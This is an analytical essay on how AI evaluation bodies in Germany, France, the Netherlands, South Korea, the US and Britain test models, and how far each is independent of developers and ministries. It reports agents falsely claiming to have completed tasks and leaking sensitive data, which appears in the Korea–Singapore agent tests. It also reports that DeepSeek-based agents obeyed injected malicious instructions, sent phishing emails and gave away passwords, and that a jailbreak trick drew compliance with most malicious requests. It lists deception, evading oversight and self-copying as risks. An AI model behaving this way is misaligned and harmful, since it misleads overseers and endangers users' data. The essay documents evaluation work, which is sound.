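Finally, the assessor judges each risk area, then each dimension, and then the application as a whole. An unmet criterion does not automatically mean failure. If equalising approval rates made the program less accurate, for example, the assessor could accept a remaining gap as long as it was reasonably small and the bank could plausibly show that it was unavoidable. This reliance on argued judgement suits a field with few settled standards, but it gives a persistent client more room to negotiate than a fixed limit on the error rate would.

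### Who supplies the evidence

Poretschkin and colleagues describe a procedure for formal conformity assessment in which the developer supplies most of the evidence. The developer writes the technical documentation, including the test results, and an expert decides whether it is plausible, complete and appropriate. An assessor may also run independent tests, which Poretschkin and colleagues say give a higher level of assurance, but their catalogue does not require this.

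In the lending example, an expert reading the bank's report could notice that it has no error rates for older applicants, but it would be much harder to notice that the bank had left difficult cases out of its test data. NPL avoided this problem when it tested police face recognition software, because it ran the software itself on photographs for which it knew the right answers.

An application can also pass assessment before it goes into use. The assessor then judges whether the planned monitoring would be adequate. An assessment during operation should also check whether anyone carries out the monitoring.

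*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) describes the catalogue as the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI but cumbersome to use. Developers who want to check everything they should do about their data, for example, have to consult all six dimensions. Many companies will therefore want help. On its *AI Assessment Catalog* web page, where the catalogue can be downloaded for free, Fraunhofer IAIS invites companies that need advice on making an application trustworthy to work with the institute.

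The results of such work are harder to find than the method. In his foreword to the catalogue, Andreas Pinkwart, a former economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, mentions successful pilot assessments with companies but names neither the companies nor the findings. He hopes that independent certification will help to secure "the competitiveness of our companies". That is a reasonable aim for an economics minister, but it gives the state an interest in companies passing.

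Fraunhofer makes some of its other work public, so other researchers can examine and criticise the methods, which they cannot do with a confidential report to a client. Fraunhofer HHI's *Evaluation of the Quality of AI Systems* lists published studies of how well models analyse heart recordings, tissue samples and chest X-rays. HHI also developed test criteria for medical AI in a project with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which published the work.

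### LNE's robots, speech tests and competitions

LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, is a public industrial and commercial establishment, the French legal form for state bodies that sell services. It has evaluated AI since 2008 and reports more than 1,500 evaluations in fields such as medicine, defence and autonomous vehicles. That is roughly 90 a year, which suggests that LNE is experienced. But LNE does not specify what it counts as one evaluation, so the total could count several versions of one product, or many entries in one competition, separately. It also does not indicate how many systems performed poorly.

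LNE runs tests itself. For a mobile robot, it can begin with a simulation in which the robot's algorithm controls a modelled machine in several million variations of its surroundings. This is cheap and repeatable but cannot show whether the robot's own computer is fast enough. LNE can then put the real robot in front of a 300-degree screen, while motion-capture cameras make a digital copy in the simulation follow its movements. This shows how the robot reacts with its actual computing power and battery. LNE also runs tests on physical courses with rough ground, handles and valves, and in a chamber where it can change the temperature. For speech recognition and similar software, LNE compares the output with reference answers prepared by people.

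The client normally pays for such a test and receives the report, which it can use to show regulators and customers that the system works. Small European companies may get a discount through an EU programme. LNE also sells certification of companies' processes for developing and managing AI, under a standard it wrote and the international standard ISO 42001. This certification shows that a company follows certain procedures, but not how often its product makes mistakes.

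LNE's evaluation campaigns work differently, with several teams tackling the same task. LNE describes one campaign, with funding from France's defence procurement agency and its national research agency, in which programs had to recognise people in French television broadcasts. In another, the ROSE challenge, robots had to detect and remove weeds, and LNE and the research institute Irstea tested them on image collections and in real fields. The environment and agriculture ministries supported the plan behind the challenge. For a project on translation and on telling speakers apart, LNE planned to publish the evaluation data and protocols.

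Campaigns protect the tester's independence better than individual contracts do. No participant pays for a favourable result or chooses the test, and all the teams are tested on the same data, as in NIST's open tests of face recognition. The public funder may still want to see progress, since LNE also uses the results to estimate what the funder's investment has achieved. But a funder backing several teams has less reason to want a particular team to win.

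### TNO and government algorithms

TNO had tested voting machines and measured diesel emissions before it set up its AI Oversight Lab for public bodies. The lab has worked with municipalities, agencies and ministries since 2021. According to TNO's *AI Oversight Lab*, the lab evaluates algorithms and generative AI for reliability and bias, but also helps to design systems, write ethical frameworks and train staff.

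The municipality of Nissewaard used an algorithm to select possible cases of welfare fraud and wanted to know whether it could responsibly continue. The lab interviewed municipal staff and the developer, and examined whether outsiders could verify the model, whether it behaved as intended and whether it fitted into the municipality's work. The lab concluded that Nissewaard could not use the algorithm responsibly at that time, and the municipality stopped using it.

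This is the three institutes' best example of an unwelcome finding that had an effect. The evaluators could talk to the developer and look at how people used the system, which they could not have learned from testing outputs alone. The municipality had also asked the question before deciding whether to continue, so it was probably more willing to accept a bad answer than an organisation that had already committed itself. It acted voluntarily, so another municipality could have received the same report and carried on.

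The Dutch immigration service asked for help with a model that looks for violations by recognised sponsors, the organisations officially approved to bring foreigners to the Netherlands. TNO held workshops with the service and analysed how the model handled sensitive information such as nationality. The findings went into a report to the House of Representatives, which made them harder to ignore, and the service followed the recommendations. Further research with the service then let TNO examine how the model worked in practice, but it also gave TNO more work from an organisation it had evaluated.

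The lab evaluated a generative AI application for the State Supervision of Mines, the regulator for mining and drilling. The application helps inspectors with desk research. TNO and the regulator developed the evaluation method together and then used it on the regulator's own application. The regulator could contribute its knowledge of what inspectors need, but a client that helps write a test can also steer it away from weaknesses the client already knows about or would prefer not to find.

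TNO is developing a toolkit with which organisations can evaluate AI systems repeatedly. TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026) gives the example of a municipal chatbot that does not know the town hall's opening hours and invents them. Marianne Witte-Schaaphok, a consultant at TNO, explains that this kind of failure is difficult to test for because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, several wordings may be correct, and five experts may disagree about which answer is good. Published benchmarks are often designed for an American context, and some have become too easy or have leaked into the models' training data. Developers also tend to choose benchmarks that make their products look good.

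The toolkit therefore combines benchmarks, human judgement and language models that mark other models' answers. It covers five themes:

- whether the system does its job
- bias
- energy and water use
- transparency about training data and how the model produces its answers
- the wider social and organisational effects

TNO has built a benchmark for specifically Dutch biases and improved it with contributions from the public. Its emphasis on repeatable tests is useful because an organisation can rerun them when a supplier changes the underlying model. But an organisation that uses TNO's toolkit on its own system does not get an independent evaluation. TNO provides the method, while the organisation chooses the tests and interprets the results, and it may badly want to launch the system.

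### Advising a client and then judging it

LNE makes the most explicit case for its neutrality. It argues that buyers should use a third-party evaluator because developers will be tempted to limit an evaluation to the cases that suit their products. It describes itself as a public agency that is independent of any particular interest and specialises strictly in evaluation. This specialisation removes one conflict of interest, because LNE has no AI products of its own to promote. Public ownership is a weaker safeguard, because clients can take their next contract elsewhere whoever owns the laboratory.

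LNE's services also go beyond evaluation in the strict sense. It offers to help developers improve a system until they have a viable product, advise them on data and performance measures, and assess whether they are ready for certification. A company could choose its performance measures with LNE's help, pay LNE to test the product, correct the faults LNE found, and then buy LNE's certification of the development process. LNE's certifiers might be reluctant to find the measures inadequate if their own colleagues had recommended them.

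There is a good argument for some of this advice. A laboratory that finds a dangerous fault should explain it well enough for the developer to fix it, and a small company may need an expert to explain what the rules require. The conflict becomes more serious when the adviser also issues a verdict that buyers or regulators rely on. LNE describes part of its work as helping clients get their systems past a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products under EU law and that is subject to separate independence rules. If the notified body has no ties to LNE, the final decision is made by an organisation that did not give the advice.

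Fraunhofer IAIS's catalogue serves both developers and assessors. A developer who knows the criteria in advance can build a better system, but can also learn to write documentation that looks right. An assessor from the same institute may recognise the format and reasoning and be less inclined to look for omissions. Independent tests would help because their evidence does not depend on how well the developer has written the documentation.

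Having many clients is another possible defence. An institute that does not depend on any one client is freer to criticise each of them, and both Fraunhofer and LNE work for many industries. This defence is weaker if clients generally prefer lenient testers, because each bad report may then also put off future clients. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced general-purpose models, so an institute that specialised in testing those models for their developers would have very few clients. If it lost one, it could lose both income and access to an important model.

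An institute can also assign advice and assessment to separate teams. This is easier at Fraunhofer than in a small laboratory, because one Fraunhofer institute could assess a system that another had helped to develop. Separation prevents people from assessing their own work, but it does less to address the interests they share. A scandal over a product would embarrass the whole organisation, and a large contract may benefit several of its parts.

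### Testing other people's models while building one's own

TNO helped to create GPT-NL, a language model that it describes as the Netherlands' first. TNO aims to prove with GPT-NL that organisations can deploy effective models at scale, and says the model complies with EU privacy and security rules and follows strict guidelines on data. Berry Vetjens, who directs TNO's digital technology work, presents building GPT-NL and assessing models in the AI Oversight Lab as parts of the same strategy for "sovereign", responsible AI. Fraunhofer IAIS has also built language models, through the publicly funded project OpenGPT-X. Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* promotes the organisation's own AI solutions alongside its assessment catalogue and testing tools.

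Evaluators who have collected training data and trained a model on it know where errors come from and which of a developer's explanations are plausible, which is hard to learn from outside. Governments have trouble hiring such people, so an institute that already employs them has an advantage.

The drawback is clearest when an institute compares its own model with a competitor's. If a Dutch ministry asked TNO whether to use GPT-NL or an American model, TNO would have a reputation to protect. The choice of criteria could matter as much as the scores, because a test that gave heavy weight to European control and documented training data would favour GPT-NL even if the American model answered more questions correctly. TNO has already written that the most popular non-European models lack privacy, transparency, sustainability and security. That may be true, but an American developer could reasonably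 object to being evaluated by TNO.

This conflict hardly arises in most of the lab's work. GPT-NL gives TNO no obvious reason to judge a welfare fraud algorithm in Nissewaard harshly or leniently. In the remaining cases, TNO could decline to evaluate its own model or close competitors, but that would exclude it from some of the evaluations for which its experience in building models is most valuable.

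### General-purpose models and INESIA

The three institutes' examples of their evaluations include no general-purpose model from a leading company. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024), also from Fraunhofer IAIS, helps to explain why. It uses "foundation model" to mean much the same as "general-purpose model". A tester of a self-driving car can describe the roads, weather and lighting in which the car must work, and then search those conditions systematically for weaknesses, but nobody can do this for a model that accepts almost any text. The catalogue's risk analysis also depends on knowing what the system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single use.

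Mock and colleagues therefore apply the catalogue to applications built on such a model. An assessor can check whether a bank's chatbot gives correct information about loans, even if the model inside it belongs to another company. But this check doesn't show whether the model could help someone attack a computer network. To evaluate the model itself, they write, regulators or the market would have to put pressure on its provider, because the providers have so much market power. A research institute can't get the access it would need for such an evaluation just by being competent and asking.

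France has tried to give its evaluators more influence by combining them. The national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, opened on 31 January 2025. LNE (2025) lists four members: LNE itself, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. The government's defence and security secretariat and the economics ministry's enterprise directorate jointly lead INESIA. Its tasks include evaluating the reliability of AI models, securing advanced ones and supporting regulation. LNE's expertise in measuring performance complements ANSSI's knowledge of how attackers work.

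Some of its members were still working on their methods in the second half of 2026. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that ANSSI, which was receiving many requests to examine systems that include AI, was looking for a contractor to review its approach to future evaluations. The review is a good sign, because an outside expert may find mistakes before ANSSI relies on the method. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme in September on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI.

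INESIA released its first publications on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after it opened. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents the institute's expertise as a way for France to gain influence over AI safety despite being far behind the United States and China in building models. Its summary of the news names no tested model. INESIA's independence would be particularly strained if it had to report a serious weakness in a model from Mistral, France's leading developer, because the enterprise directorate that helps run INESIA is also responsible for helping French companies grow.

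## South Korea's AI Safety Institute inside a state research institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024 as an affiliate of an existing laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which belongs to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A month later, parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which provides for the safety institute. According to the OECD's *인공지능안전연구소*, the act also supports the AI industry and sets safety obligations for high-risk and generative AI. The act took effect in January 2026, about 14 months after the safety institute opened.

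The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists its tasks as classifying the AI risks that need national attention, developing evaluation frameworks, evaluating models, and building the datasets and tools for this work. Its examples of national risks are models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people, evade human oversight or copy themselves. The institute cannot approve or stop a release. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that it supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it.

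박 (2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust. The safety budget covers the whole field, so the safety institute probably gets only part of it. The institute's testing team seems fairly small. Adan and colleagues estimate that seven Korean authors worked on each of two international test reports, compared with twelve from Singapore. The director told 김 that his staff cannot do every safety evaluation and that specialised companies should take on some fields.

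ETRI's researchers used to win outside projects to cover their research costs and pay, but 김 (2026), in *[ETRI, 출연연 전략연구사업 앞장]전략연구사업 비중 40%...임무형 R&D에 역량 집중*, reports that the government is abolishing this system and paying salaries more reliably. ETRI's president, Park Se-woong, told reporters that ETRI had been running about 600 projects a year, worth about a billion won each, and that critics compared its researchers to salespeople. He wants project-based funding to fall below 10 per cent by 2030. But according to 안 (2026), in *박세웅 ETRI 원장 "발전성 낮은 연구 줄이고, 피지컬 AI '지능'에 집중"(종합)*, he also wants to raise its annual licence income from about 60 billion won to more than 100 billion. Steadier salaries make it easier to keep a testing team together, but the licence target gives ETRI a stronger reason to stay on good terms with companies that might license its technology.

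### The Kanana evaluation

On 29 December 2025 the ministry announced the country's first safety evaluation of an AI model, Kanana Essence 1.5 from the Korean internet company Kakao. The ministry carried out the evaluation with the safety institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), according to Edaily. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that the testers used South Korea's own evaluation tools. Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than two models of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 from the French company Mistral.

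A Korean test is useful because a model can do well on safety in English and worse in Korean. But beating these two models did not prove much. By the end of 2025, Llama 3.1 was at least 13 months old, since other governments' institutes had tested a version of it in November 2024, and Kakao had built Kanana with Korean users in mind. The result may help a Korean buyer choose among the three, but it is weak evidence that Kanana is safe, because all three could have performed badly.

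One of the tools may have been AssurAI, a Korean safety dataset that TTA helped to build. Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) published it a month before the announcement. The dataset has 11,480 items, about 83 per cent of them text and the rest images, video and audio. They cover 35 risks, from weapons and fraud to excessive reliance on AI. University researchers wrote the first tenth, crowd workers produced the rest, and three people independently labelled each item. Some items are plain questions, some ask the model to play a role, and others gradually steer a long conversation towards a dangerous subject.

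Kakao employees are among AssurAI's authors. The company tried the dataset on its commercial models, and the team used the results to revise it. If the testers later used AssurAI on Kakao's model Kanana, the company would already have seen the questions and could have prepared the model for them, perhaps unintentionally. A tester could avoid this by keeping a new set of questions secret.

The ministry that announced the result also had reasons to welcome a good one, because it was working with the developer, Kakao, to build up the country's AI industry. It was spending about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 AI processors, and Kakao was one of three companies chosen to host them, according to the OECD. Kakao may also have helped to refine the test, but none of this shows that anyone adjusted the scores.

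### Forty-two models, none before release

In May 2026 the safety institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had evaluated between January 2025 and April 2026. The list named the models and the subjects of the tests but gave no detailed results, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. In August the ministry still gave the total as 42 and confirmed that the institute had evaluated none of them before their release, as Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* reports.

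The main reason is that no law or official procedure lets the safety institute receive a model before its release. The American and British institutes get some models early through arrangements with developers. The South Korean institute's director told 김 that companies do not let his staff in just because the institute wants to run an evaluation. He said access to models still has to be worked out through both diplomacy and new rules.

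He also mentioned taking part in evaluations at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI into use. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ministry, because an organisation can ask for a check of its new service even if the model inside it has been public for months. The director was also speaking in November, so some of this work may have come after the ministry's statement. A check before use can still prevent harm in that organisation, but it comes too late to affect the developer's decision to release the model.

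Testing after release makes the tester more independent when the model is open-weight, because anyone can download the model and test it without the developer's permission. With a closed model, the tester normally has only black-box access unless the developer agrees to provide more.

Some experts want the law to go further. At a government seminar in October 2026, Choi Dae-seon of Soongsil University argued that the existing legal categories do not adequately cover the most advanced models, as 서 (2026) reports in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*. Those categories classify systems by how much their use could affect people, or by the computing power involved, while the abilities of general-purpose models are spreading quickly and unpredictably. Another speaker, from the security company AIM Intelligence, called for the capacity to evaluate and control models independently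 within South Korea. Neither proposal would by itself require a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

### What the OpenAI memorandum promises

The safety institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in June 2026. According to Digital Today, the two agreed to share knowledge about evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and to exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society. They left the specific tasks and schedule for later talks. They also reportedly plan to run joint evaluations with the safety institute's Korean benchmark data.

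This could improve both sides' tests, because OpenAI knows how its own staff test for dangerous abilities and the safety institute knows which Korean questions a foreign developer is likely to overlook. But the published terms do not guarantee access to unreleased models, deeper access to released ones, or a right to publish unfavourable results. The director still listed access as unsolved five months later, which suggests the memorandum had not settled it. The ministry made separate agreements with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic in June. The plans with Anthropic include adversarial testing of AI agents.

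### Is publication really rare elsewhere?

The ministry presented the Kanana evaluation as an exception, telling Money Today that governments and public institutions very rarely evaluate commercial models and publish the results. It said Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia never had.

The same article contains a counterexample. Before a new OpenAI model was released, Britain's institute tested it on a simulated company network with a 32-stage attack that would take a security expert about 20 hours, and reported that the model completed the attack in two of ten attempts. In the international joint exercises, all of which Singapore led or helped to lead, governments also published results for named models from Meta, Google and Mistral. NIST has for years published results for hundreds of commercial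 face recognition algorithms, though the ministry presumably meant general-purpose models.

The claim is more accurate if it means detailed evaluations that a government carried out alone and published under the name of one company's model. But the Kanana announcement is not a strong example of openness either, because the safety institute did not publish comparable results for the other models it tested. 이 reports that industry observers suspected the institute was reluctant because detailed scores would have shown how far models from the state's own development project were behind the leading foreign ones.

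The practice began to change on 15 June 2026, when the safety institute published a detailed report on tests of AI agents run with Singapore. The agents sometimes looked up or passed on sensitive information while following ordinary instructions. Agents that did their tasks well were not reliably careful with data, and some claimed to have finished a task when they had not used the tools it required. The report labelled the models only A, B and C, so buyers could learn about the general problem but not which product to avoid.

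The director promised to publish as much as possible in future unless the company objects, and to withhold some names at companies' request. This is more open than publishing only a list of models, but it lets developers object to the results that the public would most need to see.

### ETRI as a developer and author of standards

ETRI builds the kind of technology that the safety institute tests. In August 2025 it began work on one of five teams the ministry had chosen to build national foundation models. ETRI reports that its team, led by NC AI, was training a model with 100 billion parameters. ETRI was the only government-funded research institute on any of the teams. It has also released its own Korean language models, called Eagle, and models that generate images.

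The director told 김 that the safety institute carried out safety evaluations for this same national project. If it did so while NC AI was still competing, one part of ETRI tested a model that another part was helping to build. Kim (2026) lists Motif Technologies, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG's AI research institute as the four competitors remaining by August 2026. If the institute carried out evaluations after NC AI left, it judged companies that had recently competed with ETRI's team. In either case, those companies could reasonably ask how the testers stayed independent of ETRI.

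ETRI's work on vision models is a clearer example of a developer choosing its own test. Its researchers added a safety component to three existing families of open models that answer questions about images, and released six models under names such as Safe LLaVA. They also released a new benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, with about 1,700 images and more than 4,000 questions and answers. In one example, the tester showed models a picture of a pickpocket and asked how to steal. Safe LLaVA refused, while ETRI reports that Korean competitors often explained the method.

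On the benchmark, Safe LLaVA responded safely 93 per cent of the time and Safe Qwen 97 per cent. ETRI had built the models' safety component to recognise 20 kinds of harmful content and then tested it on a benchmark with a similar classification, which gave the models an advantage over competitors not designed around that classification. The models may well still be safer than the originals. Other researchers can check the result because ETRI published both the models and the benchmark.

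The safety institute is partly separate from this work. It has its own director and an office in Seongnam, near Seoul, so its testers work apart from the developers day to day. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* watched its staff demonstrate their testing platform there. However, the institute's description of its tasks includes no rule against evaluating models from ETRI or ETRI's competitors. Even if the institute separated fully from ETRI, the ministry would still be in charge of both the national development project and the announcement of test results.

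ETRI's work on standards causes less difficulty. Jeon Jong-hong of ETRI proposed and co-edited ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international specification for testing AI systems, published in November 2025 after five years of work. It adapts existing software testing standards to AI. According to ETRI, it covers tests of training data, bias, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and loss of accuracy over time. Favouritism is harder to hide in this specification than in an institute's private test, because an international committee developed it and other laboratories can follow the same procedures. An editor could still favour methods that suit his employer, and the other editor works for a testing consultancy that began as an ETRI start-up. Jeon is also editing a standard for adversarial testing of AI, due in December 2027.

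### The joint testing exercises

The safety institute also tests models with its counterparts abroad. The international network of government AI institutes had published three joint exercises by October 2026, and Adan and colleagues describe each one.

In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. On one, which covered 14 languages, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

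In the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore led a test of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts, and Britain led a part on cybersecurity. A language model marked the answers in the language test, and human reviewers disagreed with it more than 5 per cent of the time in six languages, and 18.9 per cent of the time in Japanese. MLex's *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks* describes the work as a joint assessment by the British, Japanese, Singaporean and South Korean institutes. South Korea's documented part was to check and analyse the Korean answers and translate cybersecurity tests, and there is no record that it ran the models.

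The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. Automated marking was much less reliable this time, with disagreement between 15 and 41 per cent depending on the marking model. Disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. South Korea now ran models itself, varying their size and their temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. This helps to show whether a finding depends on one setup, which an institute cannot easily find out if it only checks answers from abroad.

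### Designing a test and being able to run it

Adan and colleagues use these exercises to separate two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, money and access to models that the test needs. Their framework also covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, whether the evaluation is good enough for its purpose, and whether the evaluator can publish the results and continue the work without someone else's approval.

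The two kinds of control give four configurations:

- **Extractive collaboration:** the evaluator controls neither. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study, but researchers in Spain designed and ran the evaluation.
- **Dependent innovation:** the evaluator designs the test but depends on others to run it. African researchers designed the Uhura benchmark, then tested models through the developers' online services, with free credits from OpenAI.
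- **Constrained independence:** the evaluator designs the test and controls at least some of the infrastructure, but has limited resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda ran its own speech recognition study on processors that a grant paid for.
- **Execution without design:** the evaluator runs a test that others designed. The EU AI Office did this in the third joint exercise.

Adan and colleagues recorded whether each of the ten member institutes led the joint exercises, designed new parts of them or ran models. The table shows how many times each institute did each of these, out of the exercises in which it had a documented role.

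| Institute | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
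| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Institutes ran models in all eight cases where they led an exercise or part of one, and in five of the 14 other cases where their role is documented. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and supplied the scoring method. National income alone does not explain the difference, since there is no record of Canada running models either.

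There is an innocent explanation for this pattern. Running every test on one platform is cheaper and makes the results easier to compare, and an institute that has already built the platform is a natural choice to lead. But when a developer later updates its model, an institute without its own access or computing power can't repeat the test, however good its tasks were.

The study is limited by its reliance on public documents. Lead institutes write the reports and may describe their own work more fully, so a missing record does not prove that an institute did nothing. The pilot report names only its three leaders, which leaves seven of the study's 29 records without a known role. The documents also cannot show whether Canada chose to concentrate on languages or had no other option. Adan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and also that independence and infrastructure are linked partly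 because of how they define independence. Three exercises show how this network divided its work, but they are too few to predict how it will divide future work.

South Korea is in the middle of the table. Coding it as a designer in the third exercise is fairly generous, because it varied existing tests while France and Kenya contributed new tasks. At home, the safety institute is close to constrained independence when it tests an open-weight model and has enough computing power, because it can choose the questions, run the test and repeat it. It can also design a Korean test for a closed model before release, but it needs the developer's permission to run it, which is dependent innovation.

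The framework is less informative about pressure from the ministry. Adan and colleagues count resources as the evaluator's own if nobody can withdraw them at will during the funded period. Stable state funding could meet that condition even if the ministry discouraged an embarrassing report or cut the next year's budget.

The safety institute has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, with computers and evaluation tools that Korean companies could share. The facility would help with the computing shortage and let staff test agents without the risk of a mistake spreading to other systems. Companies could also bring unreleased models there, but they would not be required to.

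## Testing models before release in the United States and Britain

The American and British institutes regularly get models before release, mainly because developers have agreed to provide them. South Korea's testers had not examined any model before its release by August 2026.

### How models reach NIST

The American arrangement began in August 2024, when NIST's AI centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests. MeriTalk reports that the centre, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's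 priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Those are the five companies that Money Today listed in August as taking part in tests before release. Meta sent executives to a White House meeting on the subject that month but was not on the list.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to be done in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

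This access is far better than most outside evaluators get, but it comes with no power over the developer. NIST describes the purpose as sharing information, encouraging "voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed. A company that disliked a finding could release the model anyway, and nothing in the announcement prevents it from ending the agreement.

### Up to thirty days

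President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave agencies other than NIST the leading role in measuring how well AI models can hack. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to set up a classified process for these measurements. The NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies must consult NIST, among other bodies.

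A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

Money Today reported that officials at the White House meeting on 4 August proposed up to 30 days' access to a model before its public release. If trusted partners get the model some weeks before the public, that period could begin after companies are already using it. The proposal covered closed models that pose significant national security risks. The participants also discussed exempting open-weight models, although a developer can withdraw a closed model if problems emerge but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

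Thirty days is enough for some tests but not all. Britain's AI Security Institute has described a system in which worrying results in a light, automated round lead to more thorough testing, and worrying results there lead to the deepest tests. The first two rounds can take four weeks together, which would leave two days for deep testing that needs several weeks. The models with the most worrying results are therefore the least likely to be fully tested in time, unless the testers skip the earlier rounds or the developer agrees to wait.

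The Congressional Research Service points to other gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, or the NSA might define covered models too narrowly. Government systems that held details of the most capable models would also be attractive targets for hackers and foreign spies.

### What is voluntary

On paper, all of this is voluntary. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing or preclearance requirement. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that participation is optional under the framework the White House completed in August. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits, because such a requirement would need a basis in statute and the order invokes none.

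But the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and frequent critic of the president, concludes from these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation also describes a de facto system of approval in *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI's own account is good evidence that it delayed a launch because the government asked. It is a reasonable guess, but not established,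 that OpenAI complied out of fear of what had happened to Anthropic.

Government pressure has mixed effects on independent testing. A developer that expects trouble from the government is more likely to hand over its model and wait for the results. But the administration, which was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, may then use the testers' findings to block one company and clear its competitor. A company facing that risk would want to know exactly which test its model had failed.

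The benchmarks in the White House framework for testing AI models are classified, and the White House had still not published the framework by mid-October. CBS News reported on the delay in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from left and right wanted the text released. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide which models the framework covers, how long the testers have, or who may see the results.

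Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to American models through no fault of its own. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published one of its fullest evaluations on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, using 19 benchmarks. Some of these were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

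The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI also tested whether agents would obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI called DeepSeek's most secure model, obeyed them 12 times as often on average as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

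Slightly biased scoring cannot easily explain differences that large. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so other researchers can repeat the tests that used public benchmarks.

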